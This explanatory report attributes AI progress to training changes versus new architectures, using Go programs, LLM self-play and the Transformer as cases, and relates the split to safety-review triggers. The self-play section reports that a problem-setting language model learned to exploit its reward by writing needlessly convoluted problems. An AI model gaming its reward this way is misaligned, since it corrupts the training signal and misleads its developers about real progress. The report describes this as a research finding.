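# How much AI progress came from training changes and how much from new architectures, and what that means for safety-review triggers

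## What counts as an architectural change, and how gains are attributed

Most current AI systems, from Go programs to the language models behind chatbots, are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions to trillions of adjustable numbers that a computer sets by working through examples. Developers have made these systems more capable by redesigning the network and by training networks of much the same design with more computation, different data or different methods. The distinction matters for forecasting and for the rules that decide when a new model needs a safety review, since every such rule rests on an assumption about where new abilities come from. Estimates of how much each kind of change has contributed vary widely, partly because a new model often includes both.

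### Networks, weights and training

A neural network consists of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers x, by a table of weights W, adds another list of weights b, and applies a simple fixed function φ, giving the output φ(Wx + b). The next layer takes that output as its input. The weights, or parameters, are the adjustable numbers that store what the network has learned. The architecture is the fixed design, which specifies the operations the network performs and how its parts connect. Two networks can share an architecture and differ in every weight, just as two copies of a spreadsheet can contain the same formulas and different figures.

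Training sets a network's weights, which usually start out random. A program runs an example through the network and computes a loss, a number for how far the output falls from the target. It then uses calculus to find which way to change each weight to lower the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly, and repeats the cycle many times. Researchers count the arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP) and call the total training compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the common approximation for language models, 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. Training a model with 10 billion weights on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

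Language models go through this process in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, and the result is a base model. Its pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text that was not in the training data. Post-training is all later training of the same weights. It includes instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good answers, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scored ones more likely. Game-playing programs often generate their attempts through self-play, meaning games against copies of themselves. Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses to answer, for instance on a long chain of reasoning.

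### Where the line runs

A training change is any change to how a network gets its weights that leaves its architecture the same. Changes to compute, data, the training objective, self-play and post-training all count. In doubtful cases, the test is whether someone who had only the finished network would find different kinds of operation in it or a different scheme of connections. If so, the architecture has changed.

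Adding more layers of the same kind changes only a network's size, and the usual convention treats this as scale. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) defines scaling up as more compute, the extra parameters and data that go with it, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". Going from 12 layers to 96 therefore counts as added compute, on the training side. The convention is harder to apply if the developer also changes the network's proportions, making it much deeper but no wider. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by holding the ratio of depth to width constant as networks get larger.

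An optimizer is the rule for adjusting a network's weights during training. It plays no part in the finished network, so a new optimizer is a training change, but its value can depend on the architecture. The optimizer Adam reduces the compute needed to train Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. Yet Gundlach and colleagues point out that most of the best LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, relied on other optimizers.

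The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens before the network processes it, is the hardest case. Its vocabulary determines the size of the network's first and last layers but not what they do, so a new tokenizer belongs with changes to the data. But the losses of two models with different tokenizers are not directly comparable, because loss is averaged per token, and a tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces leaves the model with fewer and harder predictions.

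Much of the literature defines these categories differently. Gundlach and colleagues use "algorithm" for everything except compute, including architecture. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, also counts better data as "software progress". A published rate of algorithmic progress therefore doesn't measure architectural changes alone. Prompts, external tools and extra inference compute count as neither training changes nor architectural changes, because they change neither the weights nor the architecture.

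### Compute-equivalent gain

One improvement may lower a loss by a few hundredths while another adds ten points on a mathematics test. To compare them, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, defined the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the improvement.
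2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute C, with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to match it.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the unimproved model would need 5 × 10^22 FLOP to match an improved model trained with 10^22 FLOP, the gain is 5x. This gain is specific to one measure of performance and may be quite different on another. Davidson and colleagues estimate that one fine-tuning method gave a gain of more than 3,900x at following instructions but none on many other language benchmarks.

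It may also hold at only one scale. Gundlach and colleagues replace the single number with a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. Suppose the loss, less the part that no model could remove, falls as A·C^(−a) under the old method and as B·C^(−b) under the new. Setting the two equal gives

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b).

When a and b are equal, C drops out and the improvement is worth the same factor at every scale. When b is larger, the improvement is scale-dependent and the gain grows with compute, so a change that looks negligible or even harmful in a small experiment can still help a frontier model a lot. The measured gain then depends heavily on the baseline. For a single series of models that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate, the gain grows by about 63% a year against LSTMs but stays flat at 2x against ordinary Transformers.

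### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

Compute-equivalent gain presupposes a measure of performance, and no single benchmark serves for long, because models soon score near the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which joins many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic keeps an internal version, AECI. The method resembles the one that lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C_m, each benchmark a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, and the expected score is

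σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer estimates all these values together, linking them through models tested on several of the same benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the fit uses only benchmark scores, not release dates or training compute, so analysts can compare the index with compute without circular reasoning. Each model's score comes with a 90% credible interval.

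The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 150 does not mean 15% more ability than 130. The scale has no upper limit. A ten-point gain also doesn't correspond to a fixed number of extra correct answers. WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult, but a rise from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope. Equal steps should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but they may have different consequences. Epoch AI's *FAQ* reports that, when the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of tasks that models could complete, as measured by the evaluator METR. Scores also shift when Epoch AI refits its statistical model with new data, and developers can inflate their scores by optimizing for the benchmarks.

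A single number also cannot represent a profile of skills, so a highly specialized model may score low despite excelling in its field. Attributing gains is harder still because the index does not separate better weights from more inference compute. In an earlier edition, Epoch AI scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 136 when it answered directly and 139 when the same weights could reason for up to 64,000 tokens.

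### Three ways to attribute a gain

An ablation removes or swaps one component, holds the rest fixed and measures the difference. Gundlach and colleagues did this with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They retuned the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) for each version and recorded how much compute it needed to reach the same loss. Ablation is the most direct of the methods because the experimenter decides what changes. But repeated training is expensive, so most ablations are small, and improvements that depend on scale are hardest to detect in small experiments. The result also depends on tuning. Researchers long thought one older optimizer was inherently worse for Transformers, until later work with better settings found only a very small gap.

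Gains measured by ablating one component at a time may not multiply to the combined gain. For the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, the individual gains multiply to 21.7x, but the changes together gave 7.9x. To explain the gap, they suggest an analogy with putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might perform worse there than in a Model T because the parts around it don't fit, so the test would overstate the progress in engines. Testing every other part this way would overstate its progress too.

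A statistical fit uses existing models. Ho and colleagues collected 231 language models and fitted an equation in which loss falls with the number of parameters and the amount of data, each multiplied by an efficiency factor that grows exponentially with the calendar year. They attributed any improvement that size and data didn't explain to the year, and counted it as algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens this to the Solow residual, the economic growth left after accounting for capital and labour. The approach covers a decade of models, both small and frontier-scale. An analyst can isolate the effect of one architecture by adding a term that applies only to models of that design, as Ho and colleagues did for the Transformer.

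But a residual absorbs every error in the rest of the equation. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that scale and algorithms tended to improve together, which makes their effects hard to separate, and that their equation cannot distinguish better data from better use of data. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, adds that laboratories choose their compute after seeing how good their algorithms are. If laboratories with better algorithms train on more data, the fit overestimates the contribution of data. If they train on less, it overestimates the contribution of algorithms. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of algorithmic progress of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of that correlation. The exact figures depend on his assumptions, but the objection applies to almost any estimate of this kind. Epoch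 AI found error bars running from about 1.1x to 300x a year in published estimates that rely on existing models.

The remaining method compares two models that share a base, so they have the same architecture and pretraining. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares GPT-4o with o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before it answers. It fits a curve from pretraining compute to benchmark score across OpenAI's GPT models, uses the curve to estimate the compute needed to match o1's score, and divides that by GPT-4o's compute. The resulting ratio was on the order of 10x.

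Comparing a reasoning model with its base model is a clean test of post-training when the base is documented, but it cannot measure the effect of architectural changes. The base is often uncertain. GPT-4o is only the likely base of o1, and Epoch AI considers it very possible that the later o3 came from GPT-4.1. Reasoning models also use more inference compute, so part of the gain comes from longer reasoning. A rough calculation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet attributed about half of the gain to this and half to training. Test questions may also have leaked into the training data. The base may already contain some of the improvement, too. DeepSeek-V3, the base of DeepSeek-R1, was trained partly on outputs from an earlier version of R1.

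### Why the order of changes affects the answer

Even with perfect measurements, there is a choice about how to divide gains between architecture and training. Suppose a laboratory tests all four combinations of an old and a new architecture with an old and a new training recipe. The table gives each combination's compute-equivalent gain over the old architecture with the old recipe.

| | Old recipe | New recipe |
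|---|---|---|
| Old architecture | 1x | 3x |
| New architecture | 2x | 12x |

If the architecture changes first, it produces a 2x gain, and the recipe then produces a 6x gain. If the recipe changes first, it produces a 3x gain, and the architecture then produces a 4x gain. Both accounts are correct, and both give a total gain of 12x. Because the gains multiply, their logarithms add, so they can be expressed as shares that sum to 100%. The architecture's share is log 2 / log 12, or 28%, if it changes first, and log 4 / log 12, or 56%, if it changes second.

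Averaging the two orders gives the architecture 42% of the gain and the recipe 58%. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each factor with its mean contribution over all possible orders. Ho and colleagues use the same rule to divide gains in their fitted equation. The division is a convention, so no further experiment could show that 42% was the true share.

The table also shows the Model T effect. Removing the new architecture from the finished system reduces the gain by a factor of 4, and removing the new recipe reduces it by a factor of 6. Multiplying the two gives 24x, twice the real total. Later sections report logarithmic shares where the measurements allow it. Often they do not, because few developers train an abandoned architecture with a modern recipe, and without that cell of the table, only one of the two orders can be calculated.

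### Why the split matters for safety reviews

A trigger is the condition that obliges a developer or regulator to start a safety review. It may depend on training compute, a change of architecture, a measured score, or model lineage, which is the record of the earlier weights a model was developed from. A trigger tied to one of these does not respond to an ability gained in another way. Davidson and colleagues found that most of the enhancements they surveyed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, so a rule that counts only compute could miss a large gain. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A rule based only on new architectures would miss an existing architecture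 made more capable by RL, and a rule that covered only modified versions of earlier models would miss a model trained from scratch.

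## Go programs from AlphaGo to AlphaZero: self-play and a new network, measured separately

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board wins. A typical turn offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can search every continuation. Between 2015 and 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a series of programs that overtook the best human players. DeepMind changed both the network and the training during this period, and it ran an experiment that compared the old and new networks on identical training data.

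### AlphaGo: human games, then self-play

The original AlphaGo used two kinds of network. A policy network takes a board position and gives a probability for each legal move. A value network takes a position and gives one number, an estimate of who will win. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe three stages of training:

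1. **Human games.** A 13-layer policy network learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions played on an online Go server. On positions held back for testing, it predicted the move correctly 57% of the time.
2. **Self-play.** A copy of that network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Each game ended in +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and training made the winner's moves more likely.
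3. **Position evaluation.** The improved policy network played millions more games against itself, and a value network learned to predict the winners.

The value network needed self-play because there were too few human games. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share one result, so a value network trained on human games memorized the results. Its error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then trained the network on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, and the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

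The self-play stage changed only the training. Afterwards, the network won more than 80% of its games against the version trained only on human moves. This is a lead of about 240 points on the Elo rating scale, where a 200-point lead means winning roughly three games in four.

During a match, AlphaGo combined its networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and explores the promising ones most. The policy network proposed moves. Half of each new position's score came from the value network and half from a rollout, a rapid game played to the end by a much simpler policy. The search worked better with the human-trained policy than with the stronger self-play one, presumably because people consider a wider range of moves. AlphaGo therefore still depended on human games when it beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. AlphaGo Lee, a version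 with larger networks and longer training, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

### AlphaGo Zero: search results as training targets

AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started it from random weights and gave it only the rules and the positions of the stones. It used no rollouts. A single network replaced the separate policy and value networks. It had a shared body and two outputs, the move probabilities p and the value v.

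AlphaGo Zero also changed the body of the network, from AlphaGo's plain convolutional design to a residual one. In a convolutional network, each layer scans the board for small local patterns. A residual network groups these layers into blocks and adds each block's input to its output, so each block only has to learn a correction to its input. This makes very deep networks easier to train.

Training ran in a loop:

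1. In each position, the program runs 1,600 simulations of its tree search. At every step a simulation follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value found behind that move so far. U is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high probability p and shrinks as the search revisits them.
2. The program counts how often the search visited each move and converts the counts into probabilities, π.
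3. It picks a move according to π and plays on to the end of the game. The rules then determine the result z, which is +1 if the player to move in that position won and −1 if that player lost.
4. Training adjusts the weights θ to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.
5. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it generates the next round of games.

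The loss for a single position is

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalizes wrong forecasts of the winner. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. The third penalizes large weights, which limits memorization.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search looks ahead and spends 60% of its visits on it. Training pushes the 10% towards 60%, so the next search starts from a better guess and can look further along good lines. The search finds better moves than the network would alone, and the rules give a correct result for every game, so training needs no outside examples.

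After three days of training on 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, using 4 of Google's TPU chips against AlphaGo Lee's 48. DeepMind also trained the same network on human games. That version predicted human moves better, but the self-play version was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. Because both versions had the same architecture, the difference in strength came from the training.

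### Four networks trained on the same games

To measure the effect of the architecture, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues kept the training the same. They took the last 2 million games from an earlier AlphaGo Zero run and trained four networks on them with the same loss. The networks covered every combination of plain or residual layers with separate or combined policy and value outputs. Each network then played using AlphaGo Zero's search, with five seconds per move. Residual layers added over 600 Elo, and combining the outputs added about 600 more. A 600-point lead corresponds to winning about 97% of games.

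Not all of this gain comes from design in the strict sense. The residual networks had 39 convolutional layers and the plain ones 12, and extra layers usually count as scale. A combined network also evaluates a position in one pass instead of the two that separate networks need, so it can search more positions in five seconds. The paper acknowledges this saving but considers the shared body more important, because it has to learn features useful for both tasks.

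The experiment may also understate how much the architecture contributed over a whole training run. All four networks learned from games that the best design had produced, whereas in full self-play a weaker network would have generated weaker games and then learned from them. The experiment measures what the new architecture added to the new training method. DeepMind did not report a full self-play run with the old network, so we don't know what the new method would have added to the old architecture.

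### What changed from Lee to Master to Zero

Between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero came AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. DeepMind rated all the versions in one tournament:

| Program | Network | Start of training | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Plain, separate | Human games | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Plain, separate | Human games | 3,739 |
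| AlphaGo Master | Residual, combined | Human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Residual, combined | Random weights | 5,185 |

Master had the same architecture, reinforcement learning algorithm and search algorithm as Zero, but its training started from human games, it took handcrafted features as extra input and it kept the rollouts. Zero's rating comes from a second run, which used a network of 40 blocks instead of 20 and trained for 40 days. The 327-point gap between their ratings therefore does not isolate the effect of removing human data, though it is consistent with their direct match, in which Zero won 89 of 100 games.

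Of the 1,446 points gained between Lee and Zero, 1,119 came with Master, before DeepMind stopped using human games. Self-play from a random start was therefore not the main source of the improvement, but it showed that human data was unnecessary. That matters wherever human examples are scarce or people are not very good at the task.

Master's 1,119-point gain over Lee came with a new training loop based on search as well as a new network, and Master ran on 4 chips where Lee used 48. The gain is therefore not evidence for the network alone, even though the four-network comparison gives a similar total. Both kinds of change clearly mattered, but the published results do not support a percentage for each.

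Search during play added more to AlphaGo Zero's strength than either self-play or the new network. When the network chose its most probable move without searching, its Elo rating was 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan's. The full program rated 2,130 points higher because it used inference compute to search.

### AlphaZero: one design for three games

DeepMind next tried the method on chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) used the same architecture and nearly the same settings for both games and for Go, adapting the inputs and outputs to each board. It made a few changes to the training. AlphaZero predicted an expected result, to allow for draws, and updated one network continually without test matches between versions. It also no longer used rotated and mirrored positions,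 because chess and shogi lack Go's symmetry.

In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also won 60 of 100 Go games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. The architecture was good enough to win at chess and shogi, although it suited Go best. Its convolutional layers detect the same local patterns all over the board, whereas in chess a pawn's moves depend on its row and a queen can cross the board in one turn.

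Each game had its own training run, starting from random weights. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### KataGo: a fiftyfold saving, taken apart

AlphaZero's main Go run used 5,000 TPUs for several days. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a program designed to learn with much less compute. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, after about 1.4 GPU-years of training. ELF OpenGo had used 74 GPU-years, roughly 50 times as much.

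Wu then removed one group of improvements at a time in runs of about two days. The complete program reached 1,329 Elo in that time. The last column shows how much longer training took to reach the same strength without each group.

| Component removed | Kind of change | Elo without it | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying the search length | Training | 1,242 | 1.37x |
| Forced exploration, then removed from targets | Training | 1,276 | 1.25x |
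| Predicting the opponent's reply | Training | 1,255 | 1.30x |
| Predicting the score and who owns each point | Training | 1,139 | 1.65x |
| Global pooling | Architecture | 1,153 | 1.60x |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | Mostly input | 1,168 | 1.55x |

Varying the search length is a training change that can save compute. Each game gives the value output only one result to learn from, so many quick games are best for training it. The policy output needs long searches, because short ones rarely improve on its predictions. KataGo therefore used long searches on a quarter of its moves and short ones on the rest, and trained only on positions with a long search.

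The extra predictions count as training changes because KataGo does not need them when it plays. For example, predicting who owns each point on the board shows during training which area the network misjudged, which the game's result alone would leave unclear. Global pooling changes the architecture by summarizing the whole board and passing the summary to layers that otherwise see only local patterns.

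The factors multiply to 9.1x. On a logarithmic scale, training changes account for 59% of that, global pooling for 21% and the Go-specific changes for 20%. These shares are rough because Wu removed the components one at a time. He suspects 9.1x is too low because several techniques, including global pooling, were still becoming more valuable when the short runs ended.

The gap between 9.1x and 50x is a further factor of about 5.5, some of which Wu attributes to infrastructure and implementation. KataGo also began with a small network and moved to larger ones during training, but Wu did not test the effect of this separately. By his measure, the first network needed about 1/24 as much computation per position as the last.

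More compute then improved KataGo again. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that later, stronger networks had trained for over 15,000 GPU-days, about 29 times the original 513. The paper's adversarial policies nevertheless beat KataGo, so a program with a superhuman record against ordinary opponents can still have hidden weaknesses.

### Self-play without a perfect score

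Go suits self-play unusually well. A program can use the rules to simulate every move exactly and score every finished game correctly, and a copy of itself is always an opponent of the right strength. Researchers have proved that some self-play algorithms converge to an equilibrium in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) contrasts these games with self-play in mathematics, where one model sets problems and another solves them. The two models' roles are unequal and cooperative, so the proofs for games do not carry over.

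Language-model training most resembles Go self-play when a program can check the model's answers. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model invented small programming tasks and then solved them, while a Python interpreter checked the answers. The model earned nothing for setting a task that it always or never solved. Otherwise the reward was 1 minus its success rate, so a task solved a quarter of the time earned 0.75. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, respectively, on the combined coding and mathematics tests. The method used no human-written tasks, but the models had already been pretrained on human text and code, so in that respect they were more like AlphaGo Master than AlphaGo Zero.

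Self-play can generate poor problems even when a reliable checker verifies the solutions. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found that over long runs the problem-setter learns to exploit its reward by writing needlessly convoluted problems. They worked in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematical proofs, and added a third copy of the model to judge whether each problem was clear and relevant to an unsolved theorem. Without this judge, over 80% of the invented theorems ended up with conclusions that joined alternatives with "or". With it, a 7-billion-weight model solved more of the 3,323 target problems than a 671-billion-weight model, although the smaller model produced 6.3 million outputs over its run and the larger one had four attempts per problem.

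Loss of variety is another common failure. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes training in which new questions look different but exercise the same reasoning skills. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that answers also become less varied as training proceeds. Go programs can have the same problem, so AlphaGo Zero added random noise to its search. But in Go, training on the final score still corrects habits that lose games.

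Most writing and much scientific work lack even a program that can check answers. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found that studies cluster in areas that have one. It also reports that a 7-billion-weight model learning from its own unverified answers improved from 45.3 to 50.6 on mathematics tests in three rounds, but further rounds brought little gain or lowered the score. Using another model as judge is risky too. On 150 examples chosen to test for bias towards length, formatting or a confident tone, DeepSeek-V3.2 preferred the better answer only 36% of the time. Written grading criteria raised that to 75%, still far from the certainty of a Go result.

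*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest equivalent to AlphaGo Zero's random start. One untrained Transformer wrote short computer programs, and another learned to predict their output. The program-writer was rewarded when an output pushed the learner further in the direction of its recent progress, because rewarding difficulty alone would have favoured random noise. The learner's predictions of real text, images and music improved steadily with compute, although it never trained on any. Progress was much slower when the programs were drawn from a fixed distribution, so the adaptive choice of examples was important.

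These models had fewer than 25 million weights, and the experiment does not establish whether the trend continues at larger sizes. The method can teach general patterns such as repetition and nesting, but models need data about the world to learn facts about it. Go does not have this limit because its rules determine the value of every position.

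## The Transformer: a redesign whose advantage grew with compute

In the mid-2010s, most leading language models were recurrent networks, which read text in order. The strongest of these were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, and it soon replaced recurrent networks. The Transformer uses different operations and connects them differently, so it is an architectural change by any definition. Its value is harder to state, because its lead over the LSTM grows as both get more compute.

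### How an LSTM reads text

An LSTM takes in one token at a time and updates a running summary of everything before it. The summary has two parts, a memory cell c and an output h, and each is a list of numbers. At step t the network computes

c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · g_t

h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t)

Here g_t is new content, which depends on the current token and on h_(t−1). The other three symbols are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the same inputs. The forget gate f_t sets how much old memory remains, the input gate i_t sets how much new content enters, and the output gate o_t sets how much of the cell the next step can use. For example, after a plural subject, an LSTM can store "plural" in one entry of the cell and keep that entry's forget gate near 1 until the verb arrives.

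The gates keep the error signal used in training from fading over long sequences. To learn that the word at position 1 matters at position 100, the training program has to pass this signal back through 99 steps. If each step shrinks the signal to 90% of its size, about 0.003% of it arrives. A forget gate near 1 preserves the signal, and the review *Machine Learning* (2025) calls gated units key to avoiding this "vanishing gradient".

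The gates do not speed up training. The computer must finish token 99 before it starts token 100, but graphics processors (GPUs), the usual chips for training, are fast because they do thousands of multiplications at once. Training on many texts side by side keeps a GPU busier, but memory limits this when the texts are long. An LSTM also has to fit everything it keeps from the earlier text into a fixed-size summary.

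### How attention works

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the running summary. In their Transformer each position takes information directly from the others, through an operation called attention:

1. The network multiplies each token's vector (its list of numbers) by three learned tables of weights, which gives a query, a key and a value.
2. It compares each token's query with every key by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A high score marks the other token as relevant.
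3. It divides the scores by √d_k, where d_k is the length of a key.
4. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
5. The token's new vector is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

With the queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V, the whole operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V.

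The division in step 3 keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with variance 1, their score before the division has variance d_k. Without the division, typical scores for keys of length 64 would be around 8 in size, and softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token. Small changes to the network's weights would then barely affect the result, so training would stall.

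Each layer of the original Transformer runs eight attention operations, or heads, in parallel, so that one head could follow grammar while another follows meaning. A small two-layer network then processes each position separately. Residual connections, like those in AlphaGo Zero, carry the error signal through the layers, as gates do in an LSTM. Attention alone ignores word order, so the network adds a position code to each token. When the model learns to predict text, a mask blocks attention to later tokens. One pass through the network can then predict the next token at every position using only the tokens up to that point, and the training program can score all the predictions together.

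The two designs compare as follows for a text of n tokens and vectors of length d, ignoring constant factors:

| | Recurrent layer | Attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Operations that must run one after another | n | A constant number |
| Longest path between two tokens | n steps | 1 step |
| Total operations | n · d² | n² · d |

With vectors of length 512, a text of 100 tokens takes about 26 million operations in a recurrent layer and 5 million in an attention layer. At 10,000 tokens, the attention layer takes more, about 51 billion compared with 2.6 billion for the recurrent layer. The Transformer's advantage with long contexts therefore comes from the direct path between distant tokens and from hardware that can process all of them at once, not from fewer operations. This parallelism helps in training and in reading a prompt, but a Transformer still writes its answer one token at a time.

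Vaswani and colleagues tested the design on translation, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. From English to German, the smaller of their two Transformers scored 27.3 after 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP of training. GNMT, Google's earlier system built from LSTMs, scored 24.6 with seven times as much compute. From English to French, the smaller Transformer scored 38.1, below GNMT's 39.9, but the larger one scored 41.8 with about a sixth of GNMT's compute. The systems also differed in their optimizers and tuning, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the architecture.

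### An estimate from a decade of models

Ho and colleagues supplied the standard estimate of how much algorithms, including architecture, have contributed to language modelling. Their data came from models published between 2012 and 2023 and tested on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. Their equation for a model's loss was

L = (A / N^α) · e^(−α_year (Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) · e^(−β_year (Y − Y₀)),

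where N and D are the numbers of weights and training tokens, as before, Y is the year of publication and Y₀ a reference year. The other letters are constants to estimate, and the two exponential factors represent algorithmic progress. The team tried about 90 versions of the equation and checked each by predicting the loss of models left out of the fit. In the preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

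Their estimates, extended over 2014 to 2023, imply an algorithmic gain of about 22,000x, though later papers usually give the period as 2012 to 2023. Training compute grew about a million times over the same years, making the combined gain about 22 billion times. Compute accounts for about 58% of that on a logarithmic scale. A Shapley analysis of the predicted improvement from one model to another favoured compute more strongly, attributing 60–95% to larger models and datasets and 5–40% to algorithms. Algorithms accounted for 41% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, but 7% of the improvement from an early Transformer to GPT-3.

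Ho and colleagues found that the Transformer had a 4.6% lower loss than other designs with the same number of parameters, amount of training data and year. This corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2x, with an interval from 3.3x to 45.7x, or about a fifth of all algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale. They also cite an older figure of 61x, from a comparison of a 2017 Transformer with a 2014 design on English-to-French translation.

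They had doubts about the 22,000x figure. No two models in their data differed in efficiency by even 10,000x, and they expected some innovations to work well only at large scale. Their equation cannot represent such an innovation, because its efficiency factors depend only on the year. Because frontier compute also rose nearly every year, a single innovation whose benefit grew with compute would look in their data like a series of new improvements over time.

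### Looking for the 22,000x in experiments

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the total by measuring the innovations one by one. In a small Transformer, a newer activation function (the φ in each layer) gained 1.17x, and a newer way of encoding positions gained 1.44x. Placing normalization, which keeps a network's numbers within a convenient range, before each block instead of after it gained 1.87x. The optimizer AdamW gained 1.67x over the simpler SGD, and the choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

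The team then built a "Retro Transformer" by undoing four of the changes made since 2017. The four changes' separate gains multiply to 3.55x, but the modern version was only 1.33x more efficient than the retro one. All the tested changes together, including the move from LSTM to Transformer, improved efficiency by less than 10x at this scale.

A survey of the literature added less than another factor of 10 or so. The estimates were about 2x for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, up to 1.68x for better tokenizers, and up to about 3x for better data. The whole list accounted for less than 100x, leaving a factor of several hundred unexplained.

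The team trained models of each design in a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs, to look for gains that grow with compute. They tuned the learning rates with equal effort and fitted a power law to the lowest loss each design reached at each level of compute. As compute grew, the modern and retro Transformers improved at almost the same rate, so the newer version's advantage stayed roughly constant. LSTMs improved more slowly than either, so the Transformer's lead over them widened.

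Gundlach and colleagues gave a total of 6,930x at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, and have since revised it to 3,360x. For the earlier set of results, the table uses the compute levels and rounded leads from James Tillman's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Forethought, 2026).

| | Earlier results | Revised results |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer's lead over LSTM at about 10^15 FLOP | 6x | 7.9x |
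| The same lead at about 10^17 FLOP | 28x | 29x |
| The same lead at 2017 compute levels, extrapolated | 91x | 77x |
| Total explained gain at 2023 levels, extrapolated | 6,930x | 3,360x |
| Part from LSTM to early Transformer | 725x | 352x |
| Part from Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7x | 3.7x |
| Part from everything else | 2.6x | 2.6x |

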